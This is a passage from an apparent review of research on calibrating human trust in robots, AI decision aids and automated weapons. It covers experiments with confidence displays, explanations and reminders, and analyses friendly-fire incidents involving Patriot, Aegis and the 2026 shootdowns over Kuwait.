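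Half the participants then read that the shortcut had brought them to the drop zone two minutes early. The rest read that quicksand had made the riverbed impassable and that the mission had failed. Trust ratings were then 1.6 points higher in the groups that succeeded. Kox and colleagues had expected trust in a silent robot to fall more after failure than trust in one that explained itself, but found no sign of this. Final ratings did not differ significantly between the silent robot that succeeded and the robot that explained itself but failed.

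Kox and colleagues describe explanations as a major contributor to calibrating trust, but their experiment is better evidence that explanations keep trust high. Participants heard the same explanation whether or not the shortcut worked. In half the missions, the explanation was wrong because the riverbed had not fully dried. It protected trust in both cases until the outcome of the failed missions revealed the mistake. In the third study by Dzindolet and colleagues, an explanation also raised trust in both good and bad aids.

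The experiment also measured only trust. Participants had to stay close to the robot and could not choose the bridge instead, so the results do not show how many would have left the robot at the turn.

### Robots that work without a script

Scripts and hidden operators let researchers give everyone the same experience, but they remove most of the misheard words and delays that occur with real robots. In *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, Heron and Lau (2026) ran a pilot study without scripts or hidden operators. Each participant sat alone in a room with a small social robot that conducted the whole conversation itself. The participant and robot worked together to find a missing laboratory robot, first by asking yes-or-no questions to identify one of 24 suspects, and then by searching technical logs for clues to its location.

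One version of the robot offered help and encouragement when it detected hesitation or frustration. The other gave basic guidance and otherwise helped only when asked. When communication worked well enough, people who had the more responsive robot reported significantly higher trust afterwards, but there was no reliable difference in how accurately they solved the puzzles. The difference in trust shrank as communication got worse.

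Higher trust without greater accuracy may mean that an encouraging manner makes people overestimate a robot. It could also mean that the robot helped in ways the puzzle scores did not capture. The pilot was small, and because some participants dropped out, assignment to the two versions was not fully random. The task was also safe and lasted about 25 minutes, so the study shows more about how trust forms with an autonomous robot than about what people do when a robot could hurt them.

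Lewis and colleagues describe research showing that people sometimes obey a robot even when they trust it less. Pagliarani and colleagues note that people carried out even irreversible or privacy-invading requests from a visibly faulty home robot. They therefore recommend recording how often people monitor, override or avoid a robot, as well as asking people what they think of it.

The largest gap in the research is long-term use. More than 50 million Roomba vacuum cleaners have been used in private homes, and companies are now developing humanoid robots for homes too. But Pagliarani and colleagues write that researchers have measured what people think of robots almost entirely by giving them a single questionnaire after a brief encounter. Novelty effects fade over weeks, and a robot's parts can wear out while its owner's confidence grows. A single-session study cannot show whether someone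 still watches the robot's grip after hundreds of successful handovers.

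## Ways of helping users judge when to rely

Users can become less watchful after long experience with a machine, and one bad mistake can make them stop using a helpful one. Designers and researchers have tried to correct both tendencies by telling users how reliable the machine is overall, showing its confidence in each answer, explaining its reasoning, letting users encounter failures in training, and prompting users who seem to rely on it too much or too little.

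To compare these methods, it helps to know how often people follow the machine when it is right and when it is wrong. If they follow it 80 per cent of the time when it is right and 60 per cent when it is wrong, a method that raises these figures to 90 and 70 per cent increases trust but leaves people no better at telling good advice from bad. A method that changes them to 80 and 40 per cent makes people better at choosing when to follow the machine.

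Raising trust both when the machine is right and when it is wrong can still help if the machine is usually right. Suppose users disagree with the machine on 100 yes-or-no questions, and they become 10 percentage points more likely to follow it in either case. If the machine is right on 90 of the questions, this prevents nine errors and adds one. If it is right on only 50, this prevents five errors and adds five.

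### Stating overall reliability

The simplest method is to tell users how often the machine is right, so that they can compare this with their own accuracy. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, tested this method with a transponder device that answers "friend" or "unknown". Twenty-four people identified targets in a simulation, with and without the device. Its reliability varied during the experiment, and the researchers told only half the participants how reliable it was.

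A soldier should need less evidence to shoot at a target labelled "unknown" if most such targets are enemies. Suppose friends and enemies are equally common overall, both errors are equally bad, and a soldier can tell friends from enemies by eye with a d′ of 1.5. If 60 per cent of unknown targets are enemies, the soldier should lower the response criterion by 0.27 standard deviations for those targets. If 80 per cent are enemies, the soldier should lower it by 0.92. A soldier who does not know the percentage cannot tell how far to lower the criterion.

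Wang, Jamieson and Hollands measured reliance as the change in people's response bias between working alone and working with the device. Participants who knew the device's reliability adjusted their bias to it more appropriately. Trust correlated with people's beliefs about the device's reliability and with their reliance on it, but belief and reliance did not correlate with each other. The study had 24 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

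The form of reliability information matters too. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarises a Canadian defence project that included three experiments on reliability, trust and reliance. In the third, people relied on the system more appropriately when the display integrated the reliability information than when it showed that information separately.

However, a single figure cannot show users which answers to doubt. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) had 272 people each judge 40 cases, using details such as age, education and type of employer to decide whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. One group worked alone, and the others saw suggestions from an AI system that was right in 32 of the cases. Some of those groups also received information about the system.

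One group learned at the start that the system was right 80 per cent of the time. Their odds of following a suggestion were higher than those of people who saw only the suggestions, by 32 per cent when the suggestion was right and 33 per cent when it was wrong. The increase for wrong suggestions was not statistically significant, but nothing suggests that knowing the accuracy rate helped people tell right suggestions from wrong ones. They scored 79.6 per cent on average, against 79.0 per cent for people who saw only the suggestions and 78.0 per cent for people working alone.

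### Showing confidence case by case

A machine that reports its confidence in each answer gives users a reason to follow some answers and question others. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested this with 30 instructor pilots in a moving flight simulator. Each flew 28 approaches with an aid that helped detect and handle icing. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, and the other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence. According to slides published by NDIA, a US defence industry association, the display showed the current confidence level and how it had changed over time.

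Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response to the icing when that response did not work. This is some of the best evidence for any of these methods, because the participants were experienced and the researchers measured flying performance as well as trust.

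Better-calibrated trust does not always lead to better decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) had 72 people predict from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000. Participants first gave their own answer, then chose between it and the AI system's. Some saw a confidence score, which stated how many times out of 10 the system was correct on similar people. The researchers had checked that these scores matched the system's real accuracy, so this was a best-case test of confidence scores.

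Participants who saw the system's confidence scores switched to its answer much more often when its confidence was above 80 per cent, while those who didn't see the scores switched about equally often at every level of confidence. The scores even helped when participants couldn't see the system's answer and had to decide whether to hand over a case.

Yet participants who saw the scores were no more accurate. People working alone were right in 65 per cent of cases and the system in 75 per cent. Cases that were hard for the system were also hard for people, who did worse than the system at every level of system confidence. Overriding the system when its confidence was low therefore did not make them more accurate. When its confidence was high, they usually agreed with it already, so there were few mistakes to correct.

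Knowing when an aid is weak helps only if the user does better than the aid in those cases, as Tom does in the dust example. Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants such an advantage by withholding a person's marital status from the system and telling those participants that the system lacked it. This made little difference, perhaps because the system was nearly as accurate without that information.

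Later work has applied the idea to language models. In the 2024 study *I'm Not Sure, But…*, 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. Phrases such as "I'm not sure, but…" made participants less likely to agree with its answers and more accurate overall. UC Irvine (2025) describes research in which people judged a model's reliability better when its wording matched its actual confidence.

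Highlighting individual words that the model was less sure of has worked less well. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked 400 people to answer two logic questions from an American law-school admission test and count the beans in two photographs of jars. Participants answered once alone and again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. The researchers made good and bad advice about equally common. One group saw words in red if the model had given them a probability below about 37 per cent, and in pink if the probability was between about 37 and 61 per cent.

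On the logic questions, people who saw plain advice followed it 66 per cent of the time when it was right and 56 per cent when it was wrong. With the coloured words, the figures were 52 and 38 per cent. Only the drop for wrong advice was statistically significant, but the two drops were of similar size, so the colours mainly made people rely less on the advice, whether it was right or wrong. A model's uncertainty can be about which of two synonyms to use rather than about its conclusion, and participants did not know how the researchers had chosen the colours. People who saw the coloured words also gained more confidence after wrong decisions about the advice than after right ones.

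In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) found that the level of detail in uncertainty cues significantly affected how people used and checked a language model's answers. Benk and Sokol cite another 2026 study of visual uncertainty cues, by Ojewale and colleagues, whose title begins "More is not better".

A display can also be popular without improving decisions. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) found that people preferred and trusted a design that coloured every phrase by how likely it was to be true, and that they found answers easier to check this way. But liking and trusting a display does not show that it helps people accept fewer false statements.

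### When the machine is confident and wrong

A confidence display helps only if the confidence it shows is accurate. Suppose an aid shows 95 per cent confidence in conditions unlike any in its training data, where it is correct only 60 per cent of the time. A user who is correct 75 per cent of the time alone should override it, but the display gives them a strong reason not to, and they cannot tell from the number that it is wrong.

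Behzad and colleagues tested this directly. They chose eight errors by the system, four made with suitably low confidence and four with misleadingly high confidence. One group of participants saw the confidence scores. Another saw how accurate the system had been for similar people. This figure came from a second model, which the researchers had trained to recognise the system's mistakes.

The table shows how often a 37-year-old who got eight of the ten practice cases right would follow the system, calculated from the study's statistical models.

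| Information with each suggestion | System right | System wrong, low confidence | System wrong, high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 61% | 85% |
| Overall accuracy of 80% | 95% | 69% | 88% |
| Confidence in this case | 97% | 49% | 94% |
| Accuracy for similar people | 97% | 47% | 91% |

Confidence scores made this person more likely to accept good suggestions and to reject errors that came with low confidence, but they also made the person accept nearly all the errors that came with high confidence. People often accepted those high-confidence errors even without the scores, so the cases probably misled both people and the system. If so, the scores discourage users from trying to catch the errors they are least able to catch by themselves.

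Over the 40 cases, the confidence scores would lead this person to accept about 1.1 more correct suggestions, 0.5 fewer wrong ones with low confidence and 0.4 more wrong ones with high confidence. That is an improvement, and the group's average score rose to 82.5 per cent. But if all eight wrong suggestions had come with high confidence, the person would have accepted about 1.1 more correct suggestions and 0.7 more wrong ones. Showing the confidence scores would then do more harm than good if accepting a wrong suggestion were twice as bad as rejecting a correct one.

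Behzad and colleagues hoped that a model of the system's weaknesses would be a better guide than the system's own confidence. They trained a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple questions, to predict whether the system's answer would be right. The tree's predictions were correct only 66 per cent of the time, on data where guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time. The tree also learned from errors the system made on its own training data, where the system was right 90 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent on new cases. The tree may therefore have missed weaknesses that appear only with new cases.

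People who saw this assessment accepted slightly fewer errors of both kinds than people who saw confidence scores, but the differences were not statistically significant. Their average score was 81.5 per cent, slightly below the confidence group's. The experiment shows that self-assessments and confidence scores can both help, but not that self-assessment solves the problem of false confidence.

Another approach is to show users how similar a case is to the system's training data. In the skin-cancer study by Ventura and colleagues, each photograph came with a reliability score, which measured how closely the system's processing of the image resembled its processing of training images. One prediction had a melanoma score of 98 out of 100 but a reliability score of only 11. A user who saw only the melanoma score would have had no warning that the prediction might be unreliable. However, every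 participant saw both scores, so the study cannot show whether the reliability score helped.

### Explaining the machine's reasoning

When a robot is confident but wrong, an explanation could help users catch the error by showing them the faulty reasoning behind it. In 2016, Ning Wang, David Pynadath and Susan Hill tested explanations that a simulated robot generated automatically from its decision process. In their online team task, explanations improved trust, people's understanding of the robot and the team's performance, though the effect depended on what the explanations contained.

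Explanations of single predictions have had less success. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues showed nine people how much each detail about a person had pushed the prediction towards a high or low income. They used Shapley values, which divide a prediction into parts:

prediction = base value + contribution of age + contribution of occupation + …

Orange bars showed contributions towards a high income and blue bars towards a low one. If the two colours almost balanced, the prediction only narrowly favoured one income level.

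The bars therefore contained information about the system's confidence, but users had to add up their lengths to find it. Participants followed the system about equally often whether its confidence was high or low, as they did with no explanation. Their final answers were no more accurate, and if anything slightly less so. A group of nine is far too small to rule out a useful effect, but an equally small group shown confidence scores followed the system significantly more often than the group shown explanations.

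Explanations can also persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Zhang and colleagues point out that in Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, explanations made people more willing to accept both correct and incorrect predictions. Accuracy improved anyway, because the system was right 87 per cent of the time and people working alone only 51 per cent. Dzindolet and colleagues similarly found, in the third of their 2003 studies, that explaining an aid's errors increased reliance on both good and bad aids.

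In research that UC Irvine describes, people had more confidence in a language model's answers when its explanations were longer, even when the answers were no more accurate. Adding detail to help users check an answer may therefore make them less inclined to check it.

Explanations are most likely to help when users know enough to recognize a bad reason. Zhang and colleagues mention earlier work in which explanations revealed that an image classifier was using snow in the background to identify huskies. Users can tell that this is a bad reason because they know snow is not part of a dog. A list of plausible-looking contributions from age, education and occupation gives them no such clue.

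### Letting users meet failures in training

People may take a machine's limits more seriously after they have seen it fail. In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey studied 24 people who handled faults in a simulated process-control system, using an aid that diagnosed the faults and recommended what to do. Some of them saw the aid fail on rare occasions during training. The researchers measured how much information people looked up to verify the aid's diagnoses, and later had the aid give false advice.

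People who had encountered failures in training checked the aid significantly more. The researchers concluded that this training reduces complacency but may not eliminate it. The training changes users' habits, so it does not depend on the machine detecting its own errors. But checking takes time, and the training helps little when users have no independent evidence to consult.

Seeing failures alone does not teach people when to expect the next one. In the first experiment by Zhang and colleagues, participants had 20 practice cases and learned after each one whether they and the system had been right. Those who saw no confidence scores did not follow the system significantly more often when its confidence was high than when it was low. They saw many errors but apparently could not work out what the errors had in common.

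Before the task, Ventura and colleagues showed some participants two predictions in which the system had particularly high confidence, and others two in which it had particularly low confidence. The two groups did not differ in trust or calibration. This result does not contradict the one from the simulated plant, because seeing a low-confidence prediction is a much milder experience than following bad advice and discovering the mistake.

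Participants in the skin-cancer study also never learned whether each lesion was a melanoma, which may explain why their calibration did not improve over the 15 cases. They could notice conflicting scores on the screen, but they could not discover that a convincing prediction was wrong. People need reliable feedback to learn about such errors through practice with a machine.

Training also has to make failures more common than they are in real use, or trainees may never meet one. Suppose an aid fails twice in 20 training cases but only once in 1,000 cases on the job. After 180 further cases without a failure, a user who simply counted failures would estimate the rate at 1 in 100, ten times the true figure. This overestimate could keep the user usefully alert, or lead them to reject a good aid. Trainers can reduce the risk of rejection by telling trainees that failures are more frequent in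 the exercises and giving them the actual failure rate. In work by Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce, scenario training combined with feedback reduced disuse, so training need not make people more suspicious.

### Prompting users who rely too much or too little

Users may stop noticing information that is always on the screen, so some researchers have tried to intervene only when users seem to need it. Okamura and Yamada observe in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment* that few studies had examined how to detect or correct poor calibration. Their method infers poor calibration from users' behaviour. If someone keeps leaving a task to a machine that is now less likely to succeed than they are, a signal prompts them to reconsider.

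*Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (2020) tested prompts for correcting users' reliance on automation. In the online experiment, 116 people looked for potholes with a simulated drone. They chose whether to use its automatic inspection, which became less reliable in some weather, or inspect the road themselves. The prompts made people significantly more likely to correct their reliance when they had been trusting the drone too much. According to NDIA, every type of prompt worked better than none.

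To send useful prompts, the system must detect when its own performance has dropped. In a simulation, the researchers know exactly when this happens. In real use, a drone that fails to detect that fog has impaired its vision would send no prompt when its user most needed one. Confidence displays have the same weakness.

The system must also distinguish over-reliance from justified reliance, and a user may have a good reason to rely on the machine that the system cannot detect. Suppose users rely too much on the machine in 10 of every 100 decisions. If the system sends a prompt in 80 per cent of those cases and in 10 per cent of the other 90, it will send eight justified prompts and nine unjustified ones. Users who learn that most prompts are needless may start to ignore them, as they do with other frequent false alarms.

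A permanent reminder avoids the need to detect anything. Bo and colleagues gave one group the same AI advice as before, followed by a sentence advising them to verify it. On the logic questions, people followed good advice 71 per cent of the time and bad advice 44 per cent, compared with 66 and 56 per cent without the reminder. This was the only method in the experiment that significantly improved the ratio between the two.

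That result needs confirmation. The researchers compared three methods on two tasks without correcting for the number of comparisons, so there was roughly a one-in-four chance that at least one would look successful by luck. The reminder did not improve the ratio on the bean-counting task, and it did not make people's final answers significantly more accurate on either task. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may stop noticing a reminder that never changes.

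A third group received the model's reasoning but had to work out its answer themselves. On the logic questions, they followed bad advice significantly less often than people who received a direct answer. On the bean-counting task, they had to finish a calculation, and many did not. If any movement towards the model's estimate counts as following it, they followed good advice 67 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for people who received a direct answer, and bad advice 57 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent. The extra effort made them use both good and bad advice less.

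### Effects on good and bad advice

| Method | Information given | Effect on good advice | Effect on bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall reliability (Behzad and colleagues) | How often the machine is right on average | People follow it more | People may follow it more too |
| Confidence in each case (Behzad and colleagues) | How sure the machine is of this answer | People follow it more | People follow it less if confidence is low, but more if it is high |
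| Self-assessment (Behzad and colleagues) | How accurate the machine is on similar cases | People follow it more | Similar to showing confidence |
| Explanation of a prediction (Zhang and colleagues) | What pushed the machine towards its answer | No clear change in overall reliance | No sign that people reject it more |
| Failures in training (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey) | Experience of the machine being wrong | More checking, which costs time | More checking, but some errors may still get through |
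| Prompt during overtrust (Okamura and Yamada) | A signal to reconsider | Unnecessary prompts could put people off | People rely less on the machine when its performance drops |
| Coloured words (Bo and colleagues, logic questions) | Which words the model found less probable | 66% to 52%, not significant | 56% to 38% |
| Permanent reminder (Bo and colleagues, logic questions) | General advice to verify the answer | 66% to 71%, not significant | 56% to 44%, borderline |
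| Withheld answer (Bo and colleagues, bean counting) | Reasoning without the final answer | 91% to 67% | 85% to 57% |

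## Military systems

Most experiments on trust calibration put nobody in danger, but air-defence crews work with automated systems that can kill people on their own side within seconds. Some of their mistakes have led to public investigations. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, batteries of Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen.

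John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. In 2004, the general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre asked the laboratory how crews had come to make such mistakes. The laboratory's staff read the inquiry documents, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) summarises their answer.

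### How crews learned to trust Patriot

Patriot's radar tracks objects in the air, and its computers classify each one, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. According to MIT Technology Review, the crew sees the results as icons on a screen. The system also queries aircraft transponders, a technique called identification friend or foe (IFF).

The Patriot missile system needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower, more crowded airspace, where objects are easier to mistake for one another. When the Army introduced Patriot in the 1980s, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

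That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control each step of the response. Despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army regarded Patriot as a success, came to rely on its automatic mode, and reduced crews' training and experience. Hawley warned of the risks of this approach in a 1992 paper, but could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training.

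Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked. Hawley found that developers had not fully corrected these faults and that crews' training and procedures did not cover them. Crews could therefore still believe that Patriot would never confuse an aircraft with a missile. The prevailing culture emphasised "trusting the system without question", and training consisted largely of routine drills.

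### The Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* places the first shootdown at 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003. The Tornado was returning to an air base in Kuwait when the Patriot system classified it as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, so the Patriot crew had reason to think a missile was heading for their radar.

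Caplin (2004), the British minister who reported the findings to Parliament, said the battery had followed its rules for self-defence. The Tornado's IFF equipment had also failed. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that investigators suspected a power failure and that the equipment had seemed normal to the two men on board. They had no reason to warn anyone that their aircraft might not identify itself.

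The battery was also operating autonomously, which FlightGlobal links to the battery's communications equipment. "Autonomously" here seems to mean apart from the wider air-defence network, which is different from Patriot's automatic firing mode. The Register (2004) quotes a description of the crew as inexperienced, "heavily reliant on technology" and without equipment that could have helped them identify the Tornado.

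American and British investigators emphasised different causes. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command (CENTCOM) attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the crew had followed their procedures. The British board's contributory factors, listed in Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 55403*, also included Patriot's criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles, firing doctrine, crew training and aircraft routing.

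The longer list of causes is more convincing because a failed transponder explains why nothing corrected the error, but not why Patriot misclassified an aircraft as a missile.

### The F/A-18

After the first shootdown, commanders wanted an additional check before Patriot fired again. Hawley writes that batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so none could fire until someone made it ready.

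Electromagnetic interference then caused Patriot to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers readied, intending only to prepare for a possible engagement. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know that this would happen or forgot under pressure.

The interceptor used its own seeker to look for the target in the last part of its flight. It found no ballistic missile, but it found the F/A-18, which was returning to its aircraft carrier. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain what they had hit.

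An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, arguing that there had been enough evidence to stop the interceptor after launch. Hawley considered the recommendation unfair and an example of hindsight bias, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

### Overtrust and the other causes

The two shootdowns are often cited together as examples of overtrust, but the human errors were different.

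| | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Error by the system | Classified an aircraft as an anti-radiation missile | Reported a ballistic missile that did not exist |
| Identification signals | The aircraft's transponder had failed | A reply from the aircraft would not have identified the false track as friendly |
| Communication and control | The battery was operating autonomously | The director's order had an effect the director did not intend |
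| Human error | The crew accepted the classification | The director overlooked what automatic mode would do |

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado trusted a wrong classification. Whether they trusted it too much depends on what else they had time to check. If they had no other evidence and believed that a missile was about to hit them, firing may have been reasonable given what they knew. The people who had failed to tell them about Patriot's errors bear more of the responsibility.

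The F/A-18 shootdown is weaker evidence that the director who gave the order overtrusted the system. A director who strongly doubted the missile report could have given the same order as a precaution, with the same result. To avoid the mistake, the director needed to know what Patriot would do next, which is different from knowing how often its classifications are right.

The evidence of overtrust is stronger for the Army as an organisation than for its crews. Hawley's 2007 report describes an Army culture that discouraged doubt, kept known faults out of training and put inexperienced people in key positions. Crews could hardly calibrate their trust to faults they had not been told about.

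Two (18 per cent) of the 11 Patriot engagements by US units during the invasion were against friendly aircraft. With so few engagements, the underlying rate could plausibly lie between about 2 and 52 per cent. The figure also leaves out every aircraft that passed safely, so it is a poor measure of how often Patriot misclassified the friendly aircraft it tracked.

Even a very accurate system could produce such a figure, because real missiles were rare. Suppose a system correctly classifies 99.99 per cent of friendly flights. If 20,000 friendly flights pass and the system detects all nine missiles the enemy fires, two of its 11 missile reports will be false.

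### When a crew adds no protection

Hawley concluded from these cases and his other work on Patriot that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is a "de facto fully automated system". The crew can legally and physically stop the system but cannot tell when they should.

Suppose Patriot reports 100 missiles, of which 18 are false. The table compares three crews, each of which can halt any engagement.

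| Crew's behaviour | Real missiles engaged, out of 82 | False reports engaged, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Never intervenes | 82 | 18 |
| Halts 10 per cent of engagements at random | 74 | 16 |
| Halts 5 per cent of real and 80 per cent of false engagements | 78 | 4 |

The crew that never intervenes does not change the result, and the crew that halts engagements at random just makes the system fire less often. Only the crew that can tell false reports from real ones supervises usefully, though it still lets through four more real missiles than the crew that never intervenes.

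Hawley's claim is not literally true of the F/A-18, because the launchers would have stayed on standby without the director's order. But an uncrewed battery with its launchers ready would have fired at the same false track. Keeping the launchers on standby gave people a chance to prevent the mistake, but they were not prepared to use it.

More training may not solve the problem. Hawley came to doubt that anyone could define adequate training for supervising a system like Patriot, because people are poor at staying alert when almost nothing happens. The general who commissioned the laboratory's study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Even an operator who knows Patriot's weaknesses well may need more than that minute to work out what is happening.

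### Changes after 2003

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also investigated Patriot's performance. According to SpaceNews, the board concluded that commanders had given Patriot too much autonomy, combat identification systems had performed poorly, and the military had failed to combine data from different sensors. Hawley quotes the board's recommendation to give operators more control and train them on "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises".

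More human control can make a system too slow to respond. After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which directs Patriot's operations, barred batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that there is often too little time to get such permission when a ballistic missile is approaching, and in his view the restriction effectively removed Patriot from the fight.

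Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the restriction did no harm in that war. But a policy that leaves people undefended against missiles can be a mistake even if no missile arrives. Commanders had first relied on Patriot too readily, then adopted a rule that could have caused disuse. This shifted the danger from aircrews to the people Patriot was meant to protect.

The Army also changed how it trained crews. It accepted that Patriot could be wrong, added incidents like those of 2003 to exercises, and taught operators to question the system to confirm or reject a classification. But by 2017 it had not made the training much longer, and crews still moved to other jobs before becoming proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

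Hawley argues that crews should build trust gradually, by learning from experience when to rely on the system and when to check it. In Lee and See's terms, he wants trust with high specificity. He does not oppose automation. Operators who insist on approving each shot may be overwhelmed if dozens of missiles arrive at once.

### Aegis and the USS Gettysburg

Aegis is the automated system that US Navy ships use to track threats and control their weapons. On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg, with people rather than the system deciding to fire, shot down an American F/A-18 Super Hornet over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another.

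Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) gives a timeline from the Navy's investigation. The aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman had launched strikes on the Houthis in Yemen that evening, and the Houthis responded with drones and missiles sooner than expected. Link 16, the network ships and aircraft use to share their positions, was down for about three hours. It was working again by the time the jets returned, but people on the Gettysburg wrongly believed that all friendly aircraft had landed.

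The two jets appeared on the ship's screens as "unknown". According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025), the team in the combat information centre took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. The ship fired two missiles within about a minute. The crew of the first jet saw one missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. The other missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the second jet.

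A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." But the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. The ship had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment had been failing intermittently for weeks. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that several crew members told investigators about frequent problems, yet those on duty that night did not know it had failed. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so a helicopter could land, and a radar aircraft overhead was having problems too.

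This case resembles the Royal Majesty more than the first Patriot shootdown. The Gettysburg's equipment failed to identify the jets as friendly, rather than misidentifying them as missiles, and the crew did not realise how weak the evidence from a missing identification was. As with the ground vehicles' transponders, a missing reply is strong evidence of an enemy only if nearly every friend would have replied. Knowing that a device often fails is of limited use to people who do not know whether it is failing now.

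Faulty equipment only partly explains the decision. Investigators concluded that the decision was wrong given all the information available to the commanding officer, who "had low situational awareness" and got too little help from the team. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the strike group. The Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the incident.

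The Navy found that the IFF software problem also affected other ships. By December 2025, it had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and had started 15 training initiatives. Software repairs make the system more trustworthy, and training can help crews respond when it fails. The Gettysburg needed both, as well as a reliable way for its crew to learn that the identification equipment was down.

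The case also complicates the Defense Science Board's remedy for Patriot, because requiring a person to approve a shot helps only if that person has better information than the machine, or at least different information. The Gettysburg's commander had access to such information but had lost track of the situation.

### The 2026 shootdowns over Kuwait

Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) says that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot them down during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. The statement does not mention automation or specify which weapon hit the jets.

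Some early commentators suspected the Patriot system. New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) suggests software may have been at fault, but gives no evidence and acknowledges that the cause was unknown.

News reports that week pointed instead to a Kuwaiti fighter jet. People familiar with the incident told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a missile from the ground was no longer the leading theory (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*). TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal reporter's account, based on three unnamed sources, that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired three missiles. CENTCOM declined to comment on the suspected role of Kuwaiti aircraft.

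A former US Air Force pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a pilot should first check for a friendly IFF signal and then, if there is none, identify the aircraft by sight. It was unclear whether the F-15Es had their IFF systems on. The former pilot said that even if the systems were off, that alone would not justify firing at the aircraft.

*Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026) reports that Iranian pilots said on state television in June that their own attack on an American camp had caused the confusion. The pilots had an obvious interest in claiming credit. In September, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported that public information still did not fully explain the misidentification.

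There is no public evidence that automation caused the shootdowns. Faulty IFF equipment, a misleading display or a pilot's misjudgement could each have contributed, and each would call for a different remedy. Classifying the incident as overtrust would assume a cause that investigators were trying to establish.

The same caution applies to the American F-16 that another US aircraft hit on 4 December 2026. Toropin (2026) reports in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* that CENTCOM attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting" and said a full investigation was still under way. That phrase, which the Pentagon now uses instead of "friendly fire", describes the result without indicating whether a person or a machine made the first mistake.

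### Experienced operators

Accounts of the Patriot shootdowns mention inexperience, but long service does not necessarily teach people when to doubt a machine. Hawley uses the researchers Gary Klein and Linda Pierce's term "experiosclerosis" to describe people becoming so good at routines that they struggle to adapt. A Patriot crew could pass every drill and conclude that they were ready for combat without ever having practised rejecting a false classification.

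In a US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory study, Ranes and colleagues found that 17 aviators, who averaged about 2,200 flight hours, used automation that was 70 per cent reliable about as much as automation that was 90 per cent reliable. The researchers suggest that the aviators considered both good enough when handling four tasks at once.

The aviators may have been right to use both versions equally if they would have done worse than either version by hand. Researchers cannot tell whether this was a failure of calibration without knowing how well each aviator would have performed each task unaided.

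For every additional 10 per cent of the time that aviators left the automation on, their task score was 1.06 points higher on average. Because they chose when to use it, the automation may not have caused all of the difference. Their reported workload was no lower, perhaps because they kept checking what the automation was doing.

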